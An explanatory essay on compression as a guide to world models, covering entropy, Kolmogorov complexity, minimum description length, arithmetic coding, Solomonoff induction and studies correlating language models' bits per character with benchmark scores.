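# Compression as a guide to learning world models, and why it is not the whole of intelligence

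## What is a world model, and how is the length of a description measured?

A world model is an internal representation of the state of the world and the rules by which that state changes. For example, a person waiting at a railway crossing may know that a train is two hundred metres off and moving fast, and that heavy things in motion keep moving. The person can then work out what would happen if they stepped onto the track, without trying it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) uses much the same example and traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and choose the best.

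AI researchers have kept the division into state and rules. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a world model as, at its core, something that takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), finds no consensus on the exact definition, and the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that people now apply the label even to video generators that do not represent actions.

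The Shanghai team proposes that a world model is a compression of the processes by which physical states change, built with limited computing power. This draws on the older idea that a good world model is a short one. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so the more an observer can compress the data, the more they have learned about it. Assessing that idea requires a way to measure how long a description is.

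### Bits, codes and entropy

The length of a description is measured in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely possibilities, and three bits are enough to pick one of eight, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. When possibilities aren't equally likely, an event of probability p counts as one of 1/p possibilities, so an efficient code gives it about log₂(1/p), or −log₂ p, bits. Common events therefore get shorter code words than rare ones. Morse code partly follows this pattern, using a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer strings of dots and dashes for rare letters such as Q and Z.

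In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, Shannon works through the example of a source that emits letters drawn independently from a set of four.

| Letter | Probability p | −log₂ p | Code word | Share of the average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 | 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 |
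| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 | 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 1.75 bits per letter. A code with two binary digits for every letter would use 2, so a message of 1,000 letters shrinks on average from 2,000 bits to 1,750. The message needs no gaps between letters, because no code word is the beginning of another. For example, the string 0111100 can only be read as A, D, B, A.

The code words for C and D cannot be shortened without lengthening another letter's code word. This follows from the Kraft inequality, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) set out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. In any code that a reader can decode without ambiguity, the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all code words, where l is a word's length, cannot exceed 1. The four words above already reach that limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Cutting C to two digits would raise the sum to 9/8.

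The 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits needed to record the value of an uncertain quantity. The formula is H = Σ p log₂(1/p), summed over the possible values. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy, and that some code always comes within one bit of it. The code in the four-letter example equals the entropy exactly because every probability is a power of one half. For other probabilities, coding long blocks of letters together divides the extra fraction of a bit across the whole block, which adds very little per letter.

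The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits that knowing one saves, on average, in recording the other. Suppose someone reveals only whether the next letter is A. Half the time it is, and nothing remains to record. Otherwise the letter is B, C or D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and recording it takes 1.5 bits on average. The hint therefore reduces the average number of bits needed to record the letter from 1.75 to 0.75, a saving of one bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the letter also saves one bit in recording the hint.

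Shannon's example shows why mutual information is a better measure of a connection than counting agreements. A line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. Each second, 990 digits arrive correctly, but the receiver cannot tell which ones. Correcting the errors would take another 81 bits a second, so the mutual information is 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. If the noise grows until the output is unrelated to the input, half the digits still match by chance, but the mutual information is zero.

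### The shortest program

Entropy is a property of a source and depends on the probabilities of its possible messages, so it is awkward for describing a single object. A source that can send only one of two novels has an entropy of at most one bit, however long and intricate the novels are.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure the complexity of a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Grünwald's tutorial compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program with a loop can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the sequence. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, in no particular order. Its entropy is roughly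 0.72 bits per digit, so it can be compressed to about 7,200 bits but not much further.

Most strings, like the coin tosses, cannot be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten bits shorter than itself. A description much shorter than the data therefore almost certainly captures a real pattern in them. This is the main mathematical argument for short world models.

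The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. It measures how much of x remains to be described once y is known. Kolmogorov had in mind cases such as the translation of a novel, where the original already supplies much of the plot, order and detail. Grünwald and Vitányi also show that the two theories agree when a source is simple to describe, because the average Kolmogorov complexity of its messages is then close to its entropy.

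K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. If we put a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x, we get a LISP program for x. It is longer than the Java program by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same method works in the other direction. The constant is negligible for long data but can matter a lot for short data, and Grünwald warns that the preferred explanation of a small sample may then depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

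A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one existed and was a million bits long. A programmer could wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. The loop might add a few thousand bits, so the combined program would be barely over a million bits long. By definition, no program that short can print a string of that complexity, so a program that computes K(x) for every x cannot exist. Any ordinary compressor still gives an upper limit on K(x), but nobody can know in general how far below that limit the true value lies. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that favours short programs, cannot be computed for the same reason.

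### A rule plus its exceptions

Minimum description length, or MDL, is the usable version of the idea. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978. In place of all possible programs, the modeller fixes a narrower language of candidate models, such as polynomials, and chooses the model H for which the sum

L(H) + L(D|H)

is smallest. L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D with the model's help.

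Suppose we record whether a shop was open on each of 1,024 days. Listing every day's status takes one bit a day, or 1,024 bits. If the shop closes on Sundays, apart from ten days that break the pattern, and this rule takes 50 bits to write, we can record the rule and its exceptions instead. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits, and identifying each one takes another 10, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The total is 50 + 10 + (10 × 10) = 160 bits, far fewer than 1,024, even though the rule is wrong on ten days.

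The sum also shows when to stop refining the rule. A more detailed rule that takes 120 bits and accounts for four of the exceptions brings the total to 120 + 10 + 60 = 190, which is worse. If the same 120 bits accounted for eight of them, perhaps because those were public holidays, the total would fall to 150 and the longer rule would be worth using. Grünwald illustrates this with curves. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, but writing out its coefficients takes many bits, and it usually predicts new points badly because it has fitted the noise, which statisticians call overfitting.

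The length of a description has to include both the bits in the description and the bits in whatever a reader needs to decode it. Demski's essay *Condensation*, which presents Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, gives the example of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a file of Wikipedia text. If only the compressed file counted, a contestant could shrink it to nothing by hiding the whole text inside the decompression program. Counting the size of the decompression program as well prevents this.

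MDL is a strategy for learning from limited evidence, and it does not assume that the world is simple. The model it selects can become more complex as data accumulate. If the points lie along an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly, minimizing the sum leads to polynomials of higher and higher degree as more points come in.

So far we have described lossless compression, which lets us recover the original exactly. Lossy compression permanently discards some detail, as JPEG does with photographs. If we keep the shop's rule but drop its exceptions, the record shrinks to 50 bits and is wrong on ten days. A world model of any real place has to be lossy because it can't store every detail, such as the position of every stone in the track bed at a railway crossing. The Shanghai team wants its models to discard lighting, texture and sensor noise and keep whatever is relevant to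 physical cause and effect. But we can't judge a lossy description by length alone, because the shortest one is empty. We have to decide which errors matter, and how much, before we can determine the fewest bits needed.

### Three different claims

People who connect compression with world models may be claiming that compression measures how good a model is, that it can guide the search for a model, or that intelligence is compression. These three claims are often confused, but the evidence for each is different in kind.

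A correlation between short descriptions and good performance on new data would support compression as a measure, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports one. The researchers train an image classifier on a first batch of labelled pictures, use its predictions to encode the labels of the next batch, add that batch to the training data, and repeat. The total number of bits used, minus the bits the final network would need to encode all the labels, is roughly the length of a description of the network itself. On two standard collections of small photographs, this length had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new pictures than on their training pictures. This is strong support in the setting tested, but a classifier of still photographs has no rules of change and so is not a world model in the sense used here.

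A good measure of description length may still be a poor guide for a search. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from small networks that already solved six artificial language tasks, such as matching brackets or continuing sentences in a toy fragment of English, and let an evolutionary search alter them under different scoring rules. Under the MDL sum, the networks stayed at or near the correct solution and sometimes shrank. One network for nested additions went from 967 bits to 431 without doing worse on test strings. The usual penalties, which only discourage large connection weights, let the networks drift away from the correct solution. In toy English, those networks ended 12.6% and 21.0% above the shortest possible code length for the test strings, against 2.0% for MDL.

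I would not treat this as a method for training large models. The description length of a network changes in jumps, so gradient descent, which nearly all modern training uses, cannot minimise it, and evolutionary search is slow. Even the MDL network for toy English assigned zero probability to at least one correct continuation. Because the searches started from existing solutions, the experiment mostly shows that minimising the MDL sum preserves a good model, which is easier than finding one.

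*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the Hutter Prize as based on the premise that intelligence is nothing more than the ability to compress. *An Introduction to Modular Induction* (2025) rejects this identity claim and keeps compression only as a guide. Correlations and successful searches cannot settle the disagreement, because both would look the same if compression were one of several ingredients of intelligence.

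## Why does predicting well amount to compressing well?

An efficient code gives an event of probability p about log₂(1/p) bits, so a forecast of what comes next also determines how long each code word should be. Arithmetic coding puts this into practice by using any predictor's symbol-by-symbol forecasts to encode the whole message as a single binary string.

### From forecasts to a code word

Suppose a weather station records each day as dry or wet. On the first day, its predictor gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. After that, it gives a probability of 3/4 to the same weather as the day before. The station has to send the message "dry, dry, wet".

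The coding program starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each day, it splits the current interval into a lower part for dry and an upper part for wet, sized in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and keeps the part that matches the actual weather.

| Day | Current interval | Forecast | Dividing point | Weather | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | dry 1/2, wet 1/2 | 0.5 | dry | 0 to 0.5 |
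| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | dry 3/4, wet 1/4 | 0.375 | dry | 0 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.375 | dry 3/4, wet 1/4 | 0.28125 | wet | 0.28125 to 0.375 |

The last interval is 0.09375 wide, which is 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4, the probability the predictor assigns to the whole message. Likely messages end up with wide intervals, and it takes only a few binary digits to specify a number in a wide interval.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the standard recipe for the code word, which consists of the first binary digits of the interval's midpoint. The number of digits is log₂(1/p), rounded up, plus one. Here the midpoint is 0.328125, or 0.010101 in binary, and log₂(1/0.09375) is about 3.4, so the code word is the five digits 01010. Every number that starts with 0.01010 in binary lies between 0.3125 and 0.34375, inside the message's interval, so no other message's code word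 can begin with the same five digits.

The receiver runs the same predictor and compares 0.3125 with each dividing point. The number is below 0.5, below 0.375 and above 0.28125, which gives dry, dry, wet.

Five bits is a poor result when a plain list would need only three. Rounding up adds less than one bit and the extra digit adds one more, so the code word is always less than two bits longer than log₂(1/p). But this overhead is added only once per message, however long the message is. If the weather really repeats with probability 3/4, a record of 1,000 days has an entropy of about 811 bits, and arithmetic coding needs at most two more on average.

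### The cost of a wrong forecast

The station's predictor happened to be right about the weather. In general, the predictor's distribution Q may differ from the true distribution of messages D. The code word for a message x takes about log₂(1/Q(x)) bits. Since Q(x) is a product of forecasts, one for each symbol, this length is a sum over the symbols. Developers minimise the same sum when they train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

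To find the average length, split log₂(1/Q(x)) into log₂(1/D(x)) and log₂(D(x)/Q(x)). Averaged over D, the first part is the entropy H(D). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(D‖Q), which is the average number of extra bits that come from using the predictor's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Adding the overhead gives

average code length ≤ H(D) + KL(D‖Q) + 2.

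A station that always forecasts even odds needs 1 bit a day, which is 0.19 bits more than the entropy of 0.81. An overconfident station that gives a probability of 15/16 to the same weather as the day before needs about 1.07 bits a day, which is worse than a plain list. Counting correct guesses would not distinguish this station from the accurate one, since both predict the previous day's weather and are right three days in four, but code length does because it also depends on the probabilities they assign.

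No predictor can remove the entropy term. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) point out that language has some entropy because writers have some freedom in how they continue a sentence. A model's loss can still fall below this entropy on its training text if the model memorises the text. Badger and Neligeorge prove that models trained to approach the entropy of their training data generalise better than models trained to go below it, and their experiments with small language models also favour stopping at the estimated entropy.

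The formula leaves out the length of the predictor, which the minimum description length rule and the Hutter Prize both count. If you used a network with billions of weights to compress one novel, sending the weights would take far more space than the novel, however well the network predicted the words. Good prediction shortens L(D|H), the length of the data given the model, but does not by itself show that the model is short. The sender and receiver can avoid sending the weights by each training the same network on the data as they arrive, which is how Yang, Shi and colleagues encoded their image labels.

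### From a compressor back to a predictor

If prediction and compression are the same thing, a compressor should also work as a predictor. The obvious method is to append each candidate for the next token to the text, compress the result, and give the highest probability to the candidate that lengthens the file least. Delétang and colleagues tried this in their 2024 paper *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Mazor and colleagues point out that files grow by whole bits, so a single comparison can only express odds such as 1 to 1, 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. If the true odds are 60 to 40, using even the closest of these adds about 0.014 bits per symbol, and the total excess grows in proportion to the length of the text.

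Mazor and colleagues found a conversion without this problem, for compressors that preserve order. If one message comes before another in dictionary order, its code word must also come before the other's. Arithmetic coding does this because it lays out the messages' intervals in dictionary order.

We can turn a compressor into a predictor by feeding random coin tosses to the decompressor until they form a complete code word. A code word of l digits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so the message it stands for appears with at least that probability. If the predictor uses the resulting distribution of messages, Q, then log₂(1/Q(x)) is at most the length of x's code word. If the compressor is within δ bits of the entropy on average, the predictor is too. This conversion adds no bits, whereas converting a predictor into a compressor adds up to two.

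We still need to get forecasts out of Q. The probability that a message starts with "the train" is the share of coin-toss strings that decode to messages with that beginning. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 digits, far too many to check. But if the compressor preserves order, the strings we want form one unbroken block, like the words starting with "com" in a dictionary. A binary search, which halves the range at every step, finds each end of the block in about 1,000 steps. The block's share of all the strings is the probability of the beginning. To forecast the next token, we find the block for the beginning plus that token and divide its size by the size of the first block.

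### A perfect compressor that is no help in predicting

Whether the order requirement is necessary depends on an open question in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator g turns a random n-bit seed x into a longer string, here of 2n bits, that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

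Mazor and colleagues consider a source that picks a random n-bit seed x and emits the 2n-bit string g(x) followed by x. A compressor can delete g(x) and keep only the seed, because the decompressor can compute g(x) again. The code word then has n bits, which is the entropy of the source, so no compressor can do better. This compressor does not preserve order, because sorting the messages sorts them by g(x), which leaves the seeds out of order.

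A predictor has to work from left to right, so it must predict the 2n bits of g(x) first, and an efficient predictor can do hardly better than even odds on them. Mazor and colleagues prove that for large n the excess of every efficient predictor is close to n bits or more. If a predictor did better, it would have to give the outputs of g noticeably more probability than it gives to ordinary random strings. It could then be used to tell the two apart, which by definition no efficient test can do. If n = 1,000 is large enough, the compressor needs 1,000 bits, while the loss of any efficient predictor is close to 2,000 bits or more.

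Reversing the message so that the seed comes first removes the difficulty, because a predictor then needs n bits for the seed and can compute the rest. The entropy is the same in either order. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes three apparent paradoxes of information theory, including the idea that information does not depend on the order of data. It attributes them partly to the theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power.

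Every good predictor therefore yields a good compressor, with little qualification. If one-way functions exist, only compressors that preserve order are guaranteed to yield good predictors. If they do not exist, even in a weaker form that is hard to reverse only at infinitely many input lengths, then any efficient compressor yields an almost equally good predictor.

Mazor and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why predictors built from compressors have performed so much worse than language models, but the proof does not establish that. It uses an artificial source, and ordinary English does not obviously have a seed hidden at the end of each page. They also note that the best language models use far more computing power than ordinary compressors.

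The result matters for world models because they have to run forward from the present. A compressor can read the whole record before it starts encoding, so a very short description of a finished record may rely on something that nobody could have worked out while events were unfolding.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Arithmetic coding can use any predictor but does not provide one. Ray Solomonoff looked for a predictor that would work even for an observer who knows nothing about the source. He had discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap while studying physics at the University of Chicago (*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*). In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he proposed taking a universal computer, which can run any program, and basing the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the programs that make the computer print it.

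Imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for every digit. A particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). The probability of a sequence x is the total for all the programs whose output begins with x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum leaves out any program that is just another program in the sum with extra digits added. To predict the next digit, Solomonoff's method compares P for the sequence followed by 0 with P for the sequence followed by 1.

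Suppose a sequence has alternated between 0 and 1 for a hundred digits, and we consider only two programs that could have produced it. One is 20 bits long and prints alternating digits forever. The other is 30 bits long, alternates for a hundred digits and then repeats the last one. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the alternation continues. In the full theory, infinitely many programs contribute to the prediction, each with a weight that depends on its length.

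This method's guarantee also comes from code lengths. Suppose the true source is a random process whose probabilities a program can compute, and the shortest such program has K bits. The sum includes the true process with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so P(x) is at least about 2⁻ᴷ times the true probability of x. Taking logarithms shows that a code based on P is at most about K bits longer than one designed by someone who knew the source, however long the message is. Those K bits correspond to L(H) in the minimum description length sum.

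Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* restates a bound on prediction error from a 1978 paper. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability at each digit, added up over the whole sequence. Its expected total is less than about (K ln 2)/2, or 0.35K. Hutter's *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (2000) gives the same formula, up to a constant. For a source with K = 1,000, the expected total is less than about 347. A miss of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, even if the sequence never ends.

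The bound does not restrict when those errors happen, so a system that has predicted well in one domain may still predict poorly in another. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then starts receiving questions about linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds needs a longer program, so K is larger and the bound allows many new errors.

### Why no computer can run it

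Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the obstacle with an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each digit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns the pattern. Any predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

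We could approximate Solomonoff's predictor by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and the estimates of P(x) would rise towards the true value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such estimates, and Sterkenburg notes that it can get worse before it converges. At some point we have to stop and use the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument against such predictors applies to it.

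Solomonoff maintains in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". A version with a time limit may predict well on the data someone cares about, but the guarantee for all computable sources does not cover it, so its success needs a separate explanation.

### From a short code to the world

The shortest description of data has to exploit the data's regularities. Those regularities come from whatever produced the data, so, according to the argument for world models, the description must encode what produced them. Suppose a camera at a railway crossing records a passing train. A compressor that treats every frame separately has to describe the train again each time. If it represents the train as one object with a position and a speed, it can describe the train once and then store small corrections for thousands of frames.

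*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) proposes a scientific method in which researchers test their theories by using them to compress large databases without loss. Burfoot argues that trying to compress natural images leads to something very close to computer vision, and trying to compress text to something very close to computational linguistics.

I think we can infer a real pattern from a shorter code, because very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. If a model was finished before a video was recorded and still saves thousands of bits when used to compress it, luck is not a plausible explanation.

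Inferring a cause from a pattern is less reliable, because different causes can produce the same data. A clock can show the same times whether a pendulum or a quartz crystal drives its hands, so no compressor can determine which it is from a record of the times alone. Solomonoff's theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees that the forecasts approach the true probabilities but not that they reveal the mechanism behind them.

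Even a cause that leaves traces may not be worth describing. If a fact about train timetables takes 500 bits to state and saves 300 bits on a week of video, the shortest account omits it. Over ten weeks the fact might save 3,000 bits, and the shortest account would then include it. More data, and more varied data, make the inference stronger.

A sentence about trains comes most directly from the person who wrote it, so the shortest description of a library has to capture writers' habits and errors along with the facts they describe. If most of the books repeat the same mistake, encoding that mistake makes the description shorter.

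### How much depends on the language

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In the alternating-digits example, the program that breaks the pattern took 30 bits. Another universal computer might have a 5-bit built-in instruction for that behaviour. If the program for endless alternation still takes 20 bits, the odds are now 32,768 to 1 that the next digit breaks the pattern. The same kind of guarantee holds for both computers, but with different values of K.

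The translation argument from Grünwald's tutorial limits the difference in shortest description length to a constant for any two languages fixed in advance. But Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the languages after we have a particular sequence, the difference for that sequence can be as large as we like. For any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are even sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

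In 1960 Solomonoff hoped that the choice of computer would hardly matter for sequences with enough information. He later treated this choice as a way to include prior knowledge. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he suggests giving short definitions to concepts that a researcher expects to be useful, which lowers K and therefore the error. In his abstracts, he adds that good predictions usually require a different version of the universal distribution for each problem domain.

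A constant of even a few million bits is small compared with a year of video. Assuming that objects persist, for instance, should shorten the description in any language people would seriously consider. But when two accounts are nearly equal in length, which one is shorter may depend entirely on the language. A researcher who picks a language with a short name for trains has put part of the world model in by hand.

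Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's framework has solid philosophical foundations as well as excellent theoretical results. Sterkenburg doubts that those results support a preference for simplicity. The proof requires only that every computable hypothesis have some positive weight, and many different weightings meet that condition. Because infinitely many hypotheses share a finite total, almost all of them must get tiny weights. We can always describe the result as a preference for short descriptions in some language, but the theorem doesn't justify picking the language in which our favourite theories are short. Sterkenburg seems right to me, and the case for short world models has to depend on how well particular languages have worked on real data.

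### What a limited learner finds

Even when the data and the language are fixed, a real learner will usually miss the shortest program. A pseudorandom generator can turn a seed of a few hundred bits into a million digits. The best description of those digits is the generator plus the seed, but no efficient learner can tell them from random digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduces epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes whatever such an observer cannot predict, such as the output of pseudorandom generators and chaotic systems.

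The gap between the ideal model and a practical one can also favour recognisable concepts. The shortest program for the crossing video might consist of the laws of physics and an early state of the universe, with no separate part for trains. That program could be unreadable and would take far too long to run. A learner with limited time does better to store a description of trains directly, even though this makes its model longer than the ideal one.

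Sterkenburg argues that calling neural networks approximations of Solomonoff's predictor tells us nothing about them, because for any computable predictor we can define a universal computer and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. He discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions, where "simple" means that a standard compression algorithm can shorten them. He considers this a useful starting point for asking which kinds of data suit this tendency. Language models already compress text far better than older general-purpose programs, so they have picked up real regularities. Researchers have to examine the networks themselves to learn whether these include regularities in how trains behave, or only in how people write about trains.

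## Do language models that compress better also perform better?

Arithmetic coding uses a language model's predictions to compress files, so anyone with a trained model can measure how well it compresses. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) measured this on text, and on photographs and recorded speech, which the models had almost certainly never seen in training.

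### A text model that compresses photographs

The largest model they tried was Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks, and cut everything into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it had to predict each pixel using only the earlier pixels in the same patch and what it had learned from text.

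The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original. gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors, PNG is a standard lossless format for images, and FLAC is one for sound. The results for these four are from the uncut files.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
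| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on photographs and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract reports even better ratios for Chinchilla, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech, against 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC (its result on the short pieces). The specialised formats were not very hard to beat here, since LZMA2 also narrowly beat both.

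The photographs and speech are better evidence than the text. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% on text may come partly from memory. It cannot have memorised the photographs, so it must have picked up their regularities while compressing them. The small network could not do this, and it more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech, because a confident wrong forecast takes more bits than no forecast.

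The last row includes the model's own size in the compressed total. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. It saves about 147 megabytes per gigabyte compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text to make up for the size of its weights. The small network's weights add less than one percentage point. Delétang and colleagues found that each file size has a best network size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save.

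The Wikipedia text comes from the Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, launched in 2006 to encourage work on intelligent systems. Because the contest counts the size of the decompression program, Chinchilla would score far worse than gzip. The raw compression ratio, which leaves out that size, is the fairer measure of how well a finished model predicts.

### Bits per character and benchmark scores

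*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared raw compression with performance across 31 publicly available language models with 1.3 billion to 72 billion weights. It measured performance by average scores on 12 benchmarks: five on knowledge and common sense, three on writing Python code and four on mathematics.

For each area they collected about 100 million characters of matching text: web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They used the newest text available, mostly from autumn 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens of different lengths, so bits per token would not be comparable across models.

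Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the points lay close to a straight line. The Pearson correlation, which is −1 for a perfect falling line and 0 for no linear relation, was −0.93 for the overall averages and about −0.95 within each area. The overall figure covers only the general-purpose models, at most 19 of the 31, because the specialised code and mathematics models were tested only in their own areas.

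Scores typically fell about 3 points above or below the overall line, so bits per character can separate a weak model from a strong one but cannot rank two models of similar ability. The measure needs little text, though, since the correlation in the knowledge area levelled off at about three million characters. Fresh text is also easier to find than fresh exam questions.

The result depends on which text the models compress. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, the correlation was much weaker. For MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, the correlation was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks. When models solved school mathematics problems by writing Python programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than compression of either alone.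 Because a model's compression score varies with the text, saying that one model compresses better than another means little without specifying the text.

Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted. A separate test, which looks for benchmark questions that a model predicts suspiciously well, suggested that the three had been trained on some of the benchmark's questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics correlation, which seems reasonable because they had evidence besides the high scores. The correlation therefore describes only models whose developers had not trained them on the benchmark.

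### A line or a curve?

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), Xuyang, Luo and colleagues tested newer code models on the same coding benchmarks and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They suspected that this was due to the benchmarks and the way models answer them. All three benchmarks test Python, and a model that can solve a problem can still lose the point by leaving a placeholder in its answer or formatting it badly.

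They therefore assembled tests in several programming languages that cover writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They also briefly trained every model on 4,995 extra examples, which taught the expected answer format and was meant to add no new knowledge. After this training, empty answers from the model StarCoder2-3B on one benchmark fell from 136 to 1.

With these changes a strong relation returned, but between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. The correlation was −0.956, both on public code from 2024 and on a private collection. In a logarithmic relation, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, rather than adding the same number of points as it would in a linear one. For example, if saving a tenth of a bit per character raises a score from 20 to 30, saving another tenth would raise it to 45, compared with 40 if the relation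 were linear.

Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The exact shape is not very important. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well it and a straight line fitted, and neither can continue indefinitely, because scores stop at 100%. The relation was weaker for single tasks than for all tasks together, and it was poor for the database language SQL, which they attribute to training data dominated by Python. They conclude that bits per character cannot yet replace the benchmarks.

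We learn more from the fact that the correlation disappears and returns than from its shape. Bits per character seems to track how well a base model could do after a little training in how to answer, which can differ a lot from how well it does when first given the test.

### What could produce the correlation?

Part of the relation between compression and performance follows from how the two are measured. Bits per character is the training loss, measured on new text and in different units. Huang and colleagues scored MMLU by taking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the compression and MMLU scores they compared both come from the model's predictions. We should expect a model that predicts textbooks well to also tend to prefer the right answers to textbook questions.

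Scale and data could produce much of the remaining correlation. Larger networks trained on more and better text compress better and also score better, so the two abilities would correlate even if they had little to do with each other. Huang and colleagues compared models with different designs and training data, but they did not hold size or data fixed.

The results with mismatched texts are evidence against model size being the whole explanation. If size alone drove both compression and scores, compression of web pages should predict mathematics scores about as well as compression of mathematics papers does. But the content of the training data could still be a common cause, since a model trained on more mathematics will both predict mathematics papers better and solve more problems. A sharper test would compare the scores of networks that reach the same number of bits per character in different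 ways, such as a small network trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less.

Post-training makes the relation harder to apply to the models people use. After a base model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Huang and colleagues excluded such models because they predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text, and so are no longer general-purpose compressors. This further training can make a model more useful but worse at compressing a web page. Huang and colleagues assumed that a model's abilities come mainly from the first stage and change little afterwards. But the empty answers from StarCoder2-3B show how much even a brief second stage can change benchmark results.

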